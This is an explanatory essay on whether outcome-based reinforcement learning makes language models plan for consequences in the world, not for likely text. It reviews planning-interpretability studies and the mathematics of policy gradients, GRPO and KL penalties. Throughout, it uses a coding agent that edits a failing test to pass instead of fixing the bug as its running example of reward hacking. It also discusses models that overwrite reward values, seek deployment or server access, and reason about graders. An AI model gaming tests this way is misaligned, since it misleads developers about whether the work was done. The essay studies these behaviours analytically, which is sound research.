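# Whether outcome-based reinforcement learning shifts language model lookahead toward world consequences

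## How does planning for text differ from planning for outcomes?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how each document in an enormous collection continues. In post-training, developers make the model useful to people, and much of this work now consists of rewarding it for results, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests. Some of the model's computation concerns what comes later in its output. It is an open question whether rewarding results changes the target of this computation from a likely continuation of the text to a state of affairs outside the text. The answer affects how well people can predict what these models will do in situations that developers did not train or test them on.

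### Predicting documents and producing results

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution, $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. Pre-training raises the probability of whichever token came next in the real document. A passage about repairing a boiler therefore has the same effect on training whether or not the repair worked. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, calls a network that has only been pre-trained a *base model*.

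Reinforcement learning starts from a different framework. In the standard form, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, an agent takes an action, the action changes the state of an environment, and the agent receives a reward for the new state. For language models, the model is the agent and its text is the action. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) applies the word "environment" to any external evaluator of that text, but for questions about planning it helps to distinguish the environment from the grader. The *environment* consists of the things the model can act on and receive observations from, such as files, programs and servers. The *grader* is whatever assigns the score, whether an answer key, a test suite or another model acting as judge. A model can change the environment in ways the grader does not detect, and sometimes it can act on the grader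 too.

*Outcome-based reinforcement learning* raises the probability of whole responses whose end result scores well, however the model reached that result. When an automatic check gives the score, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It is usually applied to mathematics and programming, where checking is easy, but real-world events can also determine the score. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* trained a model on questions from a prediction market, where later events settled which forecasts were right. A *reasoning model* is a language model that has had further training of this kind, largely on outcomes, and writes out reasoning, called its *chain of thought*, before it answers or acts.

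Training to imitate text and training for outcomes can lead to different behaviour even when both produce sensible text. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) compares a chatbot with a doctor. A chatbot that imitates people minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between its answers and those in human text. A doctor choosing a treatment wants the patient to do well, and a system that can chat convincingly cannot necessarily choose treatments that work.

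Predicting text can require planning. A model continuing a rhymed poem, for example, does better if it chooses the rhyme before it writes the line leading up to it. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay from the end of 2024, overlooks this when it argues that pure language models have no reason to behave strategically because nobody trains them to plan ahead. The essay contrasts this with rewarding the final results of chains of thought, which it says explicitly trains models to plan. The more useful distinction is whether a model plans in order to predict text or to achieve an outcome. Anthropic's summary of the persona selection model leaves open whether post-training also gives AIs "goals beyond plausible text generation".

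### What a plan can aim at

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run commands, to fix a failing test in an online shop's software. The shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more. The test places an order of exactly £50 and checks that delivery is free. The program charges £4 because someone wrote "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to". The agent changes the comparison, runs the test, sees it pass and reports success.

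*Lookahead* is computation that represents something later and uses that representation to shape the present output. A network that represents a later word but doesn't use it is not looking ahead, nor is one that writes a sentence suited to its ending without representing that ending. In the shop example, the agent's lookahead might have either of two kinds of target, both of which lead to the same edit. A *text target* is a planned-for word, phrase or kind of continuation that the model expects the text to contain. Records of successful repairs tend to end with a remark that all tests pass, so the agent might write the steps that usually precede such a remark. An *outcome target* is a planned-for state outside the text, such as a program that charges nothing for delivery on a £50 order.

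Planning for text and planning for outcomes very often lead to the same output, because text describes consequences. People write to get things done, so predicting their writing requires working out what they are trying to do. Marks and colleagues give an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and the model's continuation has him give a lukewarm reference that leaves her chances slim. The model had only learned to continue documents, but it wrote a character who chooses his words for their effect on the world. Similarly, a good predictor of text about a competent engineer will write what a competent engineer would do, including checking that the repair has worked.

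To show how this happens in miniature, Andreas imagined an encyclopaedia written in equal shares by three kinds of author. One believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, even where they contradict each other. He trained a small language model on 10,000 such articles without labelling who wrote which. A simple linear readout from the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. The network's internal state therefore represented the kind of author, and that representation controlled what it wrote. The experiment does not demonstrate lookahead, because it uses a toy model and an author's beliefs are not a later event. But it illustrates how a predictor could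 infer an author's goal and write text that serves it while remaining a predictor. Andreas claims only that real models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of this sort.

Planning for text and planning for outcomes lead to different behavior on tasks that a typical engineer would do badly. A model that predicts what engineers write will reproduce their common mistakes and give up where they usually do, because those failures are likely to appear in the text, whereas a model that targets an outcome doesn't have this reason to fail.

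Outcome targets come in three kinds. The first is the *intended result*, such as the shop's customers paying the right delivery charge. The second is the *grader's verdict*, such as the test suite recording a pass. The third is *effects beyond the task*, such as developers continuing to use the model or the model keeping its access to a server. An agent that rewrites the test to accept a £4 charge gets a pass without helping the customers. But the recorded pass, stored in a file on some machine, is as much a fact about the world as the charge on a customer's bill. Aiming for it is therefore a shift away from text, though not the shift the developers intended.

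*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, draws fine distinctions between these aims. If it found a suitable bug, a model that seeks reward on the episode (the set of actions that share one reward) would overwrite the reward value used in training, even if the tests still failed and the log still showed a low score. "The verdict" might therefore mean the test result, the logged score or the value used to update the network. A model that seeks influence would give up reward if that made developers more likely to deploy it. The essay distinguishes both from a model that enters the expected answer to a faulty test by rote, which need not have any aim concerning reward.

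Three terms for behaviour around graders are easy to confuse. *Reward hacking* is scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, as in the example of the rewritten test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses *reward-seeking* to mean representing the grader and adjusting behaviour to what the model believes the grader rewards. A model can hack without seeking reward if it has only learned to mark difficult tests as "skip", and a reward-seeking model can do honest work if it believes honest work is what the grader rewards. The paper also leaves open whether the model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, so a model that seeks the grader's approval may also be pursuing effects beyond the task. Researchers at OpenAI use *metagaming* for reasoning about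 grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. A model may reason this way and then ignore its conclusions about the grader.

### Imitation, habit and pursuit

Three hypotheses compete to explain what a reasoning model does when it sits down, so to speak, to the failing test.

Under *continued imitation*, the model still writes likely text, and outcome-based training has changed only whose text it predicts. It now predicts what a more persistent and successful engineer than the average one on the internet would write. Marks and colleagues describe a similar "operating system" view, in which the network is like a simulation engine, the helpful assistant is like a person inside the simulation, and any goals belong to that character.

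A *learned habit* is behaviour that was rewarded in training and continues unchanged even when evidence shows that it no longer serves any purpose. Højmark and colleagues recall a game-playing agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right. As long as the coin stayed there, nobody could have told by watching whether the agent was seeking the coin or just running to the right.

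*Flexible pursuit* is behaviour that adapts its means to circumstances in order to reach the same result. The blogger nostalgebraist (2026) makes much the same distinction between pursuit and what he calls reflexes in *models may behave differently in graded episodes*. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make a similar formal proposal in *Discovering Agents*, where an agent is, roughly, a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects on the world.

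Three changes to the shop example pull the hypotheses apart. Flexible pursuit needs two columns, since its predictions depend on the result pursued.

| Change | Continued imitation | Learned habit | Flexible pursuit of working code | Flexible pursuit of a recorded pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual fix stops working | Does what engineers in such records tend to do next: another repair, a question, an admission of defeat | Repeats the usual fix | Looks for the real fault | Looks for any route to a pass, including an edit to the test |
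| The test changes, and now wrongly requires free delivery at £45 | Conforms or objects, as engineers usually would | Makes the usual fix, which no longer yields a pass | Keeps the £50 rule and reports the faulty test | Makes the program deliver free at £45 |
| The agent learns that nobody will run the test | Does whatever an engineer would probably do on hearing this | Carries on as before | Still corrects the program and checks it some other way | Has no further reason to work on the test |

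An agent whose target lies beyond the task would not fit neatly into any of these columns. Its behaviour in the bottom row would depend on who might later look at the code and how they would respond.

The imitation column is the vaguest, which is a weakness in the hypothesis. The internet includes text by engineers who do almost anything, so a defender of imitation can always name an author whose text the model might be predicting. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires an independent estimate of the likely text, such as what the base model writes from the same starting point or what engineers are on record as doing in similar cases.

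### When text and outcome come apart

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may want the food, or it may press because pressing was rewarded in the past. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) gives two criteria for a goal-directed action: it reflects knowledge of what the action brings about, and the animal desires that result at the moment of choice. Experimenters test for knowledge by making food equally available with and without a press. They test for desire by making the food unpalatable and then measuring how often the animal presses while no food arrives. A goal-directed animal presses less in both cases. Telling the coding agent that nobody will run the test resembles making the food unpalatable, at least if the agent's goal was a recorded pass.

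Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues in which people with a little training stopped working for a food they no longer wanted, while people with extensive training kept working for it. Heavy reward for a result can therefore leave behaviour that no longer depends on that result, so a long history of reward is poor evidence of a goal. The experiment was on people, and it does not show that more reinforcement learning makes a model more habitual.

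These tests are also easier to interpret when behaviour adapts to the change than when it doesn't. Adaptation shows that something in the system was sensitive to consequences. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, warn against treating a failure to adapt as proof of habit, because a confused or forgetful actor with a goal would look the same. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, add that experimenters who do not reduce the value of an outcome far enough will mistake goal-directed actions for habits. A failure to adapt is also hard to interpret in the coding agent. Højmark and colleagues note that models can treat claims presented to them as suspect, and an agent that keeps working at a test after reading "nobody will run this test" may be treating that statement as false.

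Animal experiments separate habit from the pursuit of a goal, but they don't have to rule out imitation, because a rat is not imitating anyone. A language model that imitates an engineer will change course when the facts change, because an engineer would, so sensitivity to consequences does not by itself rule out imitation. Ruling it out requires cases where the effective step is one that the likely author of the text would not take.

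A single hypothesis doesn't have to cover everything a model does. Balleine and Dezfouli argue that habits and goals jointly control a single action. In their experiments, making an outcome less valuable caused rats to perform an action less vigorously but did not affect whether they selected it. A coding agent could likewise open every session with the same command out of habit, search flexibly for the bug, and describe its search in phrases borrowed from human engineers. The balance might also vary with context, so that the same network pursues a recorded pass when an exercise looks graded and acts like a helpful colleague in conversation.

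We can distinguish the hypotheses case by case by checking whether the agent's behaviour follows the likely text or the outcome when the two would lead to different actions. If the agent takes the step that engineers usually take, although everything on its screen indicates that the step will fail, it is following the text. If it takes a step that hardly any engineer would write down, because that step secures the working program or the recorded pass, it is following the outcome. If it keeps making an edit that is neither useful nor what an engineer would do, habit is the likelier explanation, provided the agent has understood and believed what changed.

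## What do language models look ahead to before outcome-based training?

To say that outcome-based training shifts what a model plans for, we need to know what it planned for beforehand. Pre-training can encourage a model to prepare for later tokens, even though it scores the model on one token at a time, because transformers, the networks behind almost all current language models, share computation between tokens.

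### Preparing for later tokens

A transformer carries out one fixed-size round of computation for each token. The results of each round, called hidden states, stay available when the model processes later tokens. If the model predicts a later token badly, training adjusts the computation at that token and also the earlier computations that fed into it. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient of the total error, which determines how training changes the weights, as

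$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

where $\ell_j$ is the prediction error at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the network's weights as used at position $i$. The terms in which $j$ is greater than $i$ push the network towards computations at position $i$ that pay off only later.

Hidden states often contain information about later tokens, and Wu and colleagues offered two explanations. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes something now because it will help later, even if it is useless for the next token. Under *breadcrumbs*, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones. To tell these apart, they trained "myopic" models by deleting every term in which $j$ is greater than $i$, so that errors at later tokens could not change earlier computations. The *myopia gap* is how much worse a myopic model predicts than an ordinary one,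 so a large gap means ordinary models gain a lot from pre-caching.

The first experiment used an artificial task that is hard without pre-caching. The network read a series of random numbers and sometimes had to output a sum of sines computed from the previous ten. Computing ten sines at once is difficult for a small network, but it can compute one at each step and add them up when needed. Ordinary two-layer transformers learned to do this, with a normalised error below 0.1. The myopic ones had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the error of a model that always answers zero.

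The effect was much weaker on English text. A 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture reached a prediction error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, a gap of 0.12. A version that could not use any earlier hidden states scored 5.33, so breadcrumbs accounted for most of the benefit of earlier computation. The gap grew with model size in the Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but Wu and colleagues continued training existing Pythia models instead of training new ones from scratch.

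A network can prepare for the future without representing anything in it, for example by storing a sine for later use, so pre-caching alone is not lookahead. The myopia gap shows that next-token prediction can train a model to prepare, but not whether the model represents a particular later word.

### Choosing a word before writing up to it

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) looked for such a word in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. Lindsey's team gave the model the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". They separated the model's internal activity into *features*, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line,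 features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. Without intervention, the model wrote a line ending "like a starving rabbit". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead.

The change from "starving" to "powerful" matters as much as the change of rhyme, because a model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would not alter the words before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) distinguishes two conditions. In *forward planning*, a representation of a word or concept causes the model to output it later. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits that word or concept. In the paper's example, a model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" might represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and this might cause it to write "Austin" two words later.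 But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so it has planned forward without planning backward. Lookahead requires backward planning, because the later word has to affect what the model writes now.

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test was the choice between "a" and "an". Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. They tried 458 descriptions of professions and objects on Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". Those with 4 and 8 billion got some of the "an" cases right, and only those with 14 billion or more succeeded consistently, getting more than 80% of these cases right.

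To see how the models did this, the researchers intervened on their internal features. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and strengthened other features that promoted "an". Setting these planning features to zero made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Changing the planning features had little effect where "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the more common article and a model can predict it without planning ahead.

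The smaller models failed even though they could predict what came next. In a companion task about animals leaving a group, they correctly calculated that one dog remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog". The 8-billion-parameter model handled this task perfectly, so the size at which planning appears depends on the task. Spanish was harder, and no model correctly chose the feminine article "la" more than 60% of the time.

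An article comes only one word before its noun. The same models planned much less when writing rhyming couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the sound it had to match from the end of the first line and found a word to fit. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced this sound with that of a different rhyme, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The words leading up to it also changed, but they suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had. The models were therefore planning forward, but they showed little sign of planning backward by choosing earlier words to suit the rhyme.

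The models showed hints of planning over short phrases. Boosting a feature for "night" in the middle of a children's story sometimes produced "in the night", with the two preceding words adjusted to fit. But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only 10% of such interventions produced coherent text that contained the chosen word and adapted to it.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pre-training may limit backward planning because the model always continues from the real document. If it wrongly favours "a" before "accountant", the document supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its mistake. They expect more pressure to plan in reinforcement learning, where a model continues from its own output. This is a reason to expect outcome-based training to produce more planning, though not necessarily planning for something other than text.

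### Information that a model has but does not use

The rhyming results depend on intervening in the model. Many earlier studies of planning instead used a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read information from the model's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not be using it.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compares probes with *activation patching*, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes. Ma and Rui gave models pairs of opening lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes at the words that followed. This appears to show that the models choose the rhyme in advance.

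Patching, however, showed that only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break to choose its rhyme. Replacing the hidden state there redirected the rhyme in 63% of Gemma-3-27B's samples at the most effective layer, but had almost no effect in the other 13 models, including Llama-3.1-70B. In most of those 13, changing the hidden state at the last word of the first line, "fright", did redirect the rhyme, so these models were going back to that word when they needed a rhyme.

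The patching experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each, so the 63% is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%). But a second kind of intervention, with far more data, gave the same pattern. Ma and Rui also found that just five attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, transfer the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They scored only the final rhyme and did not check whether the earlier words had adapted to it, so their positive result is evidence only of forward planning.

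Hanna and Ameisen found a similar mismatch in stories. They asked models to introduce a new animal, and for some models a probe could predict fairly well which animal the model would choose. When they copied in hidden states from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The sentences were also too generic to need a plan, because they used descriptions like "small" and "curious" that fit almost any animal.

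A model can rhyme well without planning. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which wrote a line ending in "a crunchy habit". None of its features met their criteria for planning. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last step, when the model combined the sound of "grab it" with the sense of compulsion in "had to".

### How far ahead?

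How far models look ahead seems to depend on what they have to write. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on two artificial languages. In one, the models continued sentences that followed a formal grammar. In the other, they read a list of connections between numbered points and wrote a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The researchers compressed the hidden states into summary codes and measured how much the prompt's codes revealed about the codes for each later token.

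With the grammar, this shared information had fallen to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth generated token. On the path-finding task it stayed high, and for short paths the prompt revealed more about the second intermediate point than the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal. Where there were two correct paths, the models' processing of the prompt also carried information about the one they did not write. It carried 7.6 times as much information about this alternative as about a false path when the paths were short, but only 1.45 times as much when they were longer. These measures face the same objection as probes, because the researchers did not test whether the models used the shared information.

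*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) avoids this objection with a task on which a model can't beat chance without looking ahead. Several branches of equal length lead out from a central point, and the model must name the first point on the branch that ends at a given target. The branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the right one along its whole length. It must do this with no written working, in a single forward pass (the one round of computation before it writes a token), and training scored only the final answer.

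A small transformer trained from scratch learned to look three steps ahead and failed at four. Much larger models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, reached five after further training on the task. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only test with examples in the prompt and with its written reasoning turned off, reached seven. These figures overstate how well the models look ahead, because a model passed at a given depth if it did detectably better than chance.

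Models appear to be limited mostly by their ability to discover a strategy. Models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step problems, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers managed at least 15 steps after training on easy and hard problems together. When Xu and colleagues instead taught models to write out the intermediate steps, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. Models may therefore have to write out long plans, at least when nobody has taught them the steps.

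### Which of the models were base models?

Many of the models in these experiments had already been through some post-training, so they are an imperfect baseline.

| Experiment | Models | Earlier training | What the models looked ahead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-2 design, Pythia | Text prediction only | No specific target |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Post-trained as a commercial assistant | A rhyming word |
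| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3 | Instruction-tuned, with base versions for comparison | A noun, a number or a rhyme |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Base and instruction-tuned versions | A token in a program |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3, Llama-3 | Identified by family and size only | A rhyme |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Small models trained for the study | Text prediction only | Points on a path |
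| Xu and colleagues | A small model trained for the study, and large models | None for the small model; GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were post-trained | A path to a given point |

Hanna and Ameisen traced planning features in Qwen-3 models that had been through *instruction tuning*, which is post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Their results therefore do not come from models that had only learned to predict text. Qwen-3 models can also write out reasoning before they answer, but Hanna and Ameisen switched this mode off for their couplets. The base versions were slightly better at choosing "an" but much worse at choosing "is" for a single remaining animal. The researchers attribute this to the kind of text each version had trained on, since instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics. For the base versions, they compared only the output and did not trace planning features.

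The most direct evidence about a base model comes from Nainani and colleagues, who tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B on short Python programming problems. They counted a feature as planning if it promoted a token that appeared later in the output, and if suppressing it removed that token and changed both the next token and at least one in between. They could classify 24 of 60 problems that the instruction-tuned model solved. It planned on 13 and improvised on 11. The base model solved all 11 problems on which the instruction-tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which it planned.

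That difference is weak evidence that instruction tuning improves planning. The researchers had chosen problems that the tuned model could already solve, so its perfect score was guaranteed, and the problems that involved planning may have been harder. The base model also planned, but sometimes for the wrong thing. One problem asked for a formula for the tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The tuned model planned for the "2" in the correct formula, $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. The base model planned for both that "2" and a minus sign, which led it to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, the base model wrote the correct formula. Some lookahead therefore exists before any post-training, and in this case instruction tuning seems to have improved the model's choice of what to plan for.

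### Tokens and working programs

Programming comes closest to a case where the model might be planning for something outside the text. In another of the problems, Gemma-2-2B had to write a program that sorted a list of school subjects by their marks, which were the second item in each pair. Python counts from zero, so the program needed a "1" to pick out the second item. The instruction-tuned model was already representing this "1" when it wrote a comma several tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed the representation, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

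The feature promoted the character "1", which is what a reader of Python code would expect there, so this result does not show that the model was planning for a program that sorts correctly. To find an outcome target, researchers would need a case where the likely code and the working program differ, as when the usual fix fails in the shop example. Nainani and colleagues did not test such a case, and they could not have identified an outcome target from their definition alone, because under it a plan counts only if the planned-for token appears in the output.

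The other experiments have the same limitation. A rhyme is part of a poem, and the paths in the graph tasks run between numbers listed in the prompt. Researchers have also found look-ahead in networks trained to play chess and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but those networks choose moves that change a board, whereas these language models had nothing to act on. The language-model experiments show planning for a word, a concept or a path in the text, but they did not test whether any of the models, base or post-trained, was also planning for an outcome outside the text.

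## What does rewarding outcomes select for?

In outcome-based training, a model learns from its own responses instead of text written by others, and each response counts according to its result.

### Two objectives

Pre-training adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, to maximise the log-likelihood of existing text:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

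Here $D$ is the collection of documents and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to each next token. Outcome-based training maximises the expected reward of the model's own responses:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim Q,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[r(q,y)\big]$$

where $q$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response and $r$ is the grader's score. In this setting $\pi_\theta$ is usually called a *policy*, meaning a rule for choosing actions. A response that no person would write can score 1 under the second objective, and one that thousands of people would write can score 0.

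### How a late result changes early tokens

Training improves $J$ by following its gradient. For a single prompt, $J$ is the sum over all possible responses of each response's probability times its reward. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the gradient is $\sum_y r(y)\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)$. Nobody can add up every possible response, but the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla\pi=\pi\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the sum into an average over responses that the model itself produces. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens:

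$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(y)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})\Big]$$

This is the *policy gradient*. The pre-training gradient has the same sum over tokens, but the text comes from documents and every token has a weight of 1. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, treats training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning as cases of one formula, with different sources of text and different weights on each token. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) call reinforcement learning "guess-and-check" because the model guesses, a grader checks the guesses, and next-token training then weights each guess by its reward.

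In pre-training, as Hanna and Ameisen noted, a model always continues from the real document, and it is never shown what would have followed from a different word. In reinforcement learning, it continues from its own words, and the final result determines whether those choices become more likely.

*DeepSeekMath* introduced the version of this method that many reasoning models now use, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ responses and the grader scores them. Each response then receives an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

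$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

GRPO weights every token in a response by that response's advantage. Suppose a coding agent tries to fix the free-delivery bug 16 times and passes the test 4 times. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token in a passing attempt gets a weight of 1.73 and each token in a failing attempt gets −0.58. The first token of a passing attempt gets the same weight as each token in the line that fixed the bug. GRPO also limits how far a single update can change a token's probability.

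DeepSeek used 16 responses per question to train the model that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) calls DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and it allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens, later 65,536. A token could therefore get credit for an answer that came tens of thousands of tokens later. This seems hopelessly crude, because a successful response may contain useless steps and even mistakes. Over many samples, though, much of the error cancels out. Leaving aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the average push on a token comes to

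$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid q,y_{\le t}]-\mathbb{E}[r\mid q,y_{<t}]$$

which is the expected reward once the model has written the token, minus the expected reward just before. A token that makes no difference to success gets pushed up in some responses and down in others. The cost is noise, as *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) points out. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step of the reasoning, so that a token's weight was the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and those after it.

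Outcome-based training favours tokens that lead to rewarded outcomes. But it raises their probability whether or not the network represented the outcome when it wrote them, so the policy gradient by itself is not evidence of lookahead.

### How an edited test becomes likelier without a plan

Developers often add a penalty that stops the model from moving too far from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was when reinforcement learning began. The objective becomes

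$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective as $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

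Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read this formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior, which is what the reference model would write given that the response is good. They conclude that reinforcement learning is not the right formal framework for fine-tuning language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states.

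Suppose the reference model responds to a bug with a failed attempt 90% of the time, a real fix 9% of the time and an edited test 1% of the time. The grader runs the test, so the rewards are 0, 1 and 1. With $\beta=0.2$, the formula multiplies the probability of each rewarded response by $e^5$, or about 148. The unnormalised weights are 0.90, 13.36 and 1.48, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.057, 0.849 and 0.094.

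The edited test is now more than nine times as likely as before, although the calculation includes no plan, representation of the grader or wish to pass. The reference model sometimes edited tests, and the reward multiplied the probabilities of edited tests and real fixes by the same factor, so the ratio of real fixes to edited tests is still 9 to 1. Reweighting old behaviour is enough to raise the rate of test editing from 1% to 9%, though an observer who saw that rise might reasonably suspect a new goal.

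The next table shows variations of the example. In the last row, the bug is so hard that the reference model fixes it only 0.1% of the time but still edits the test 1% of the time.

| Case | Failed attempt | Real fix | Edited test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Strong penalty, $\beta=1$ | 0.768 | 0.209 | 0.023 |
| $\beta=0.2$ | 0.057 | 0.849 | 0.094 |
| Weak penalty, $\beta=0.05$ | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
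| $\beta=0.2$, but a real fix scores 0.8 on average | 0.123 | 0.673 | 0.203 |
| $\beta=0.2$, hard bug | 0.377 | 0.057 | 0.566 |

Small differences in reward matter more as the penalty weakens. If real fixes earn an average reward of 0.8 because they sometimes break another test, the ratio of real fixes to edited tests falls to 3.3 to 1 at $\beta=0.2$. At $\beta=0.05$, the edited test would be about six times as likely as the real fix. On the hard bug, test editing dominates even though both routes earn the same reward, because the reference model was more likely to edit the test than to repair the program.

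### Weak penalties, exploration and repeated updates

Korbak and colleagues note that without any penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. If several tie, any split of probability among them is equally good, so the 9 to 1 ratio is no longer guaranteed. In practice, penalties can be very weak or absent. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001, while *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) set it to zero. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance.

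DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps of its 10,400-step training run. If training reached the best policy each time, every replacement would multiply the weight of rewarded responses by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, and two rounds at $\beta=0.2$ would have the same effect as one at $\beta=0.1$. The share of failed attempts in the example would drop from 0.057 to about 0.0004. A penalty whose reference model is regularly replaced slows the model's departure from its starting point but doesn't determine how far it eventually goes.

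Real training may stop well short of the best policy, and the path it takes affects which rewarded behaviour survives. In the simplest case, the network has one adjustable score for each of the three responses and follows the exact policy gradient with no penalty. The gradient raises each rewarded response's score in proportion to its current probability, so at first the score for the real fix rises nine times as fast as the score for the edited test. By the time the probability of failure has fallen to 0.057, the probability of the real fix has reached 0.934 and that of the edited test is 0.0095, slightly below where it began. The penalised optimum with the same success rate edits tests about ten times as often.

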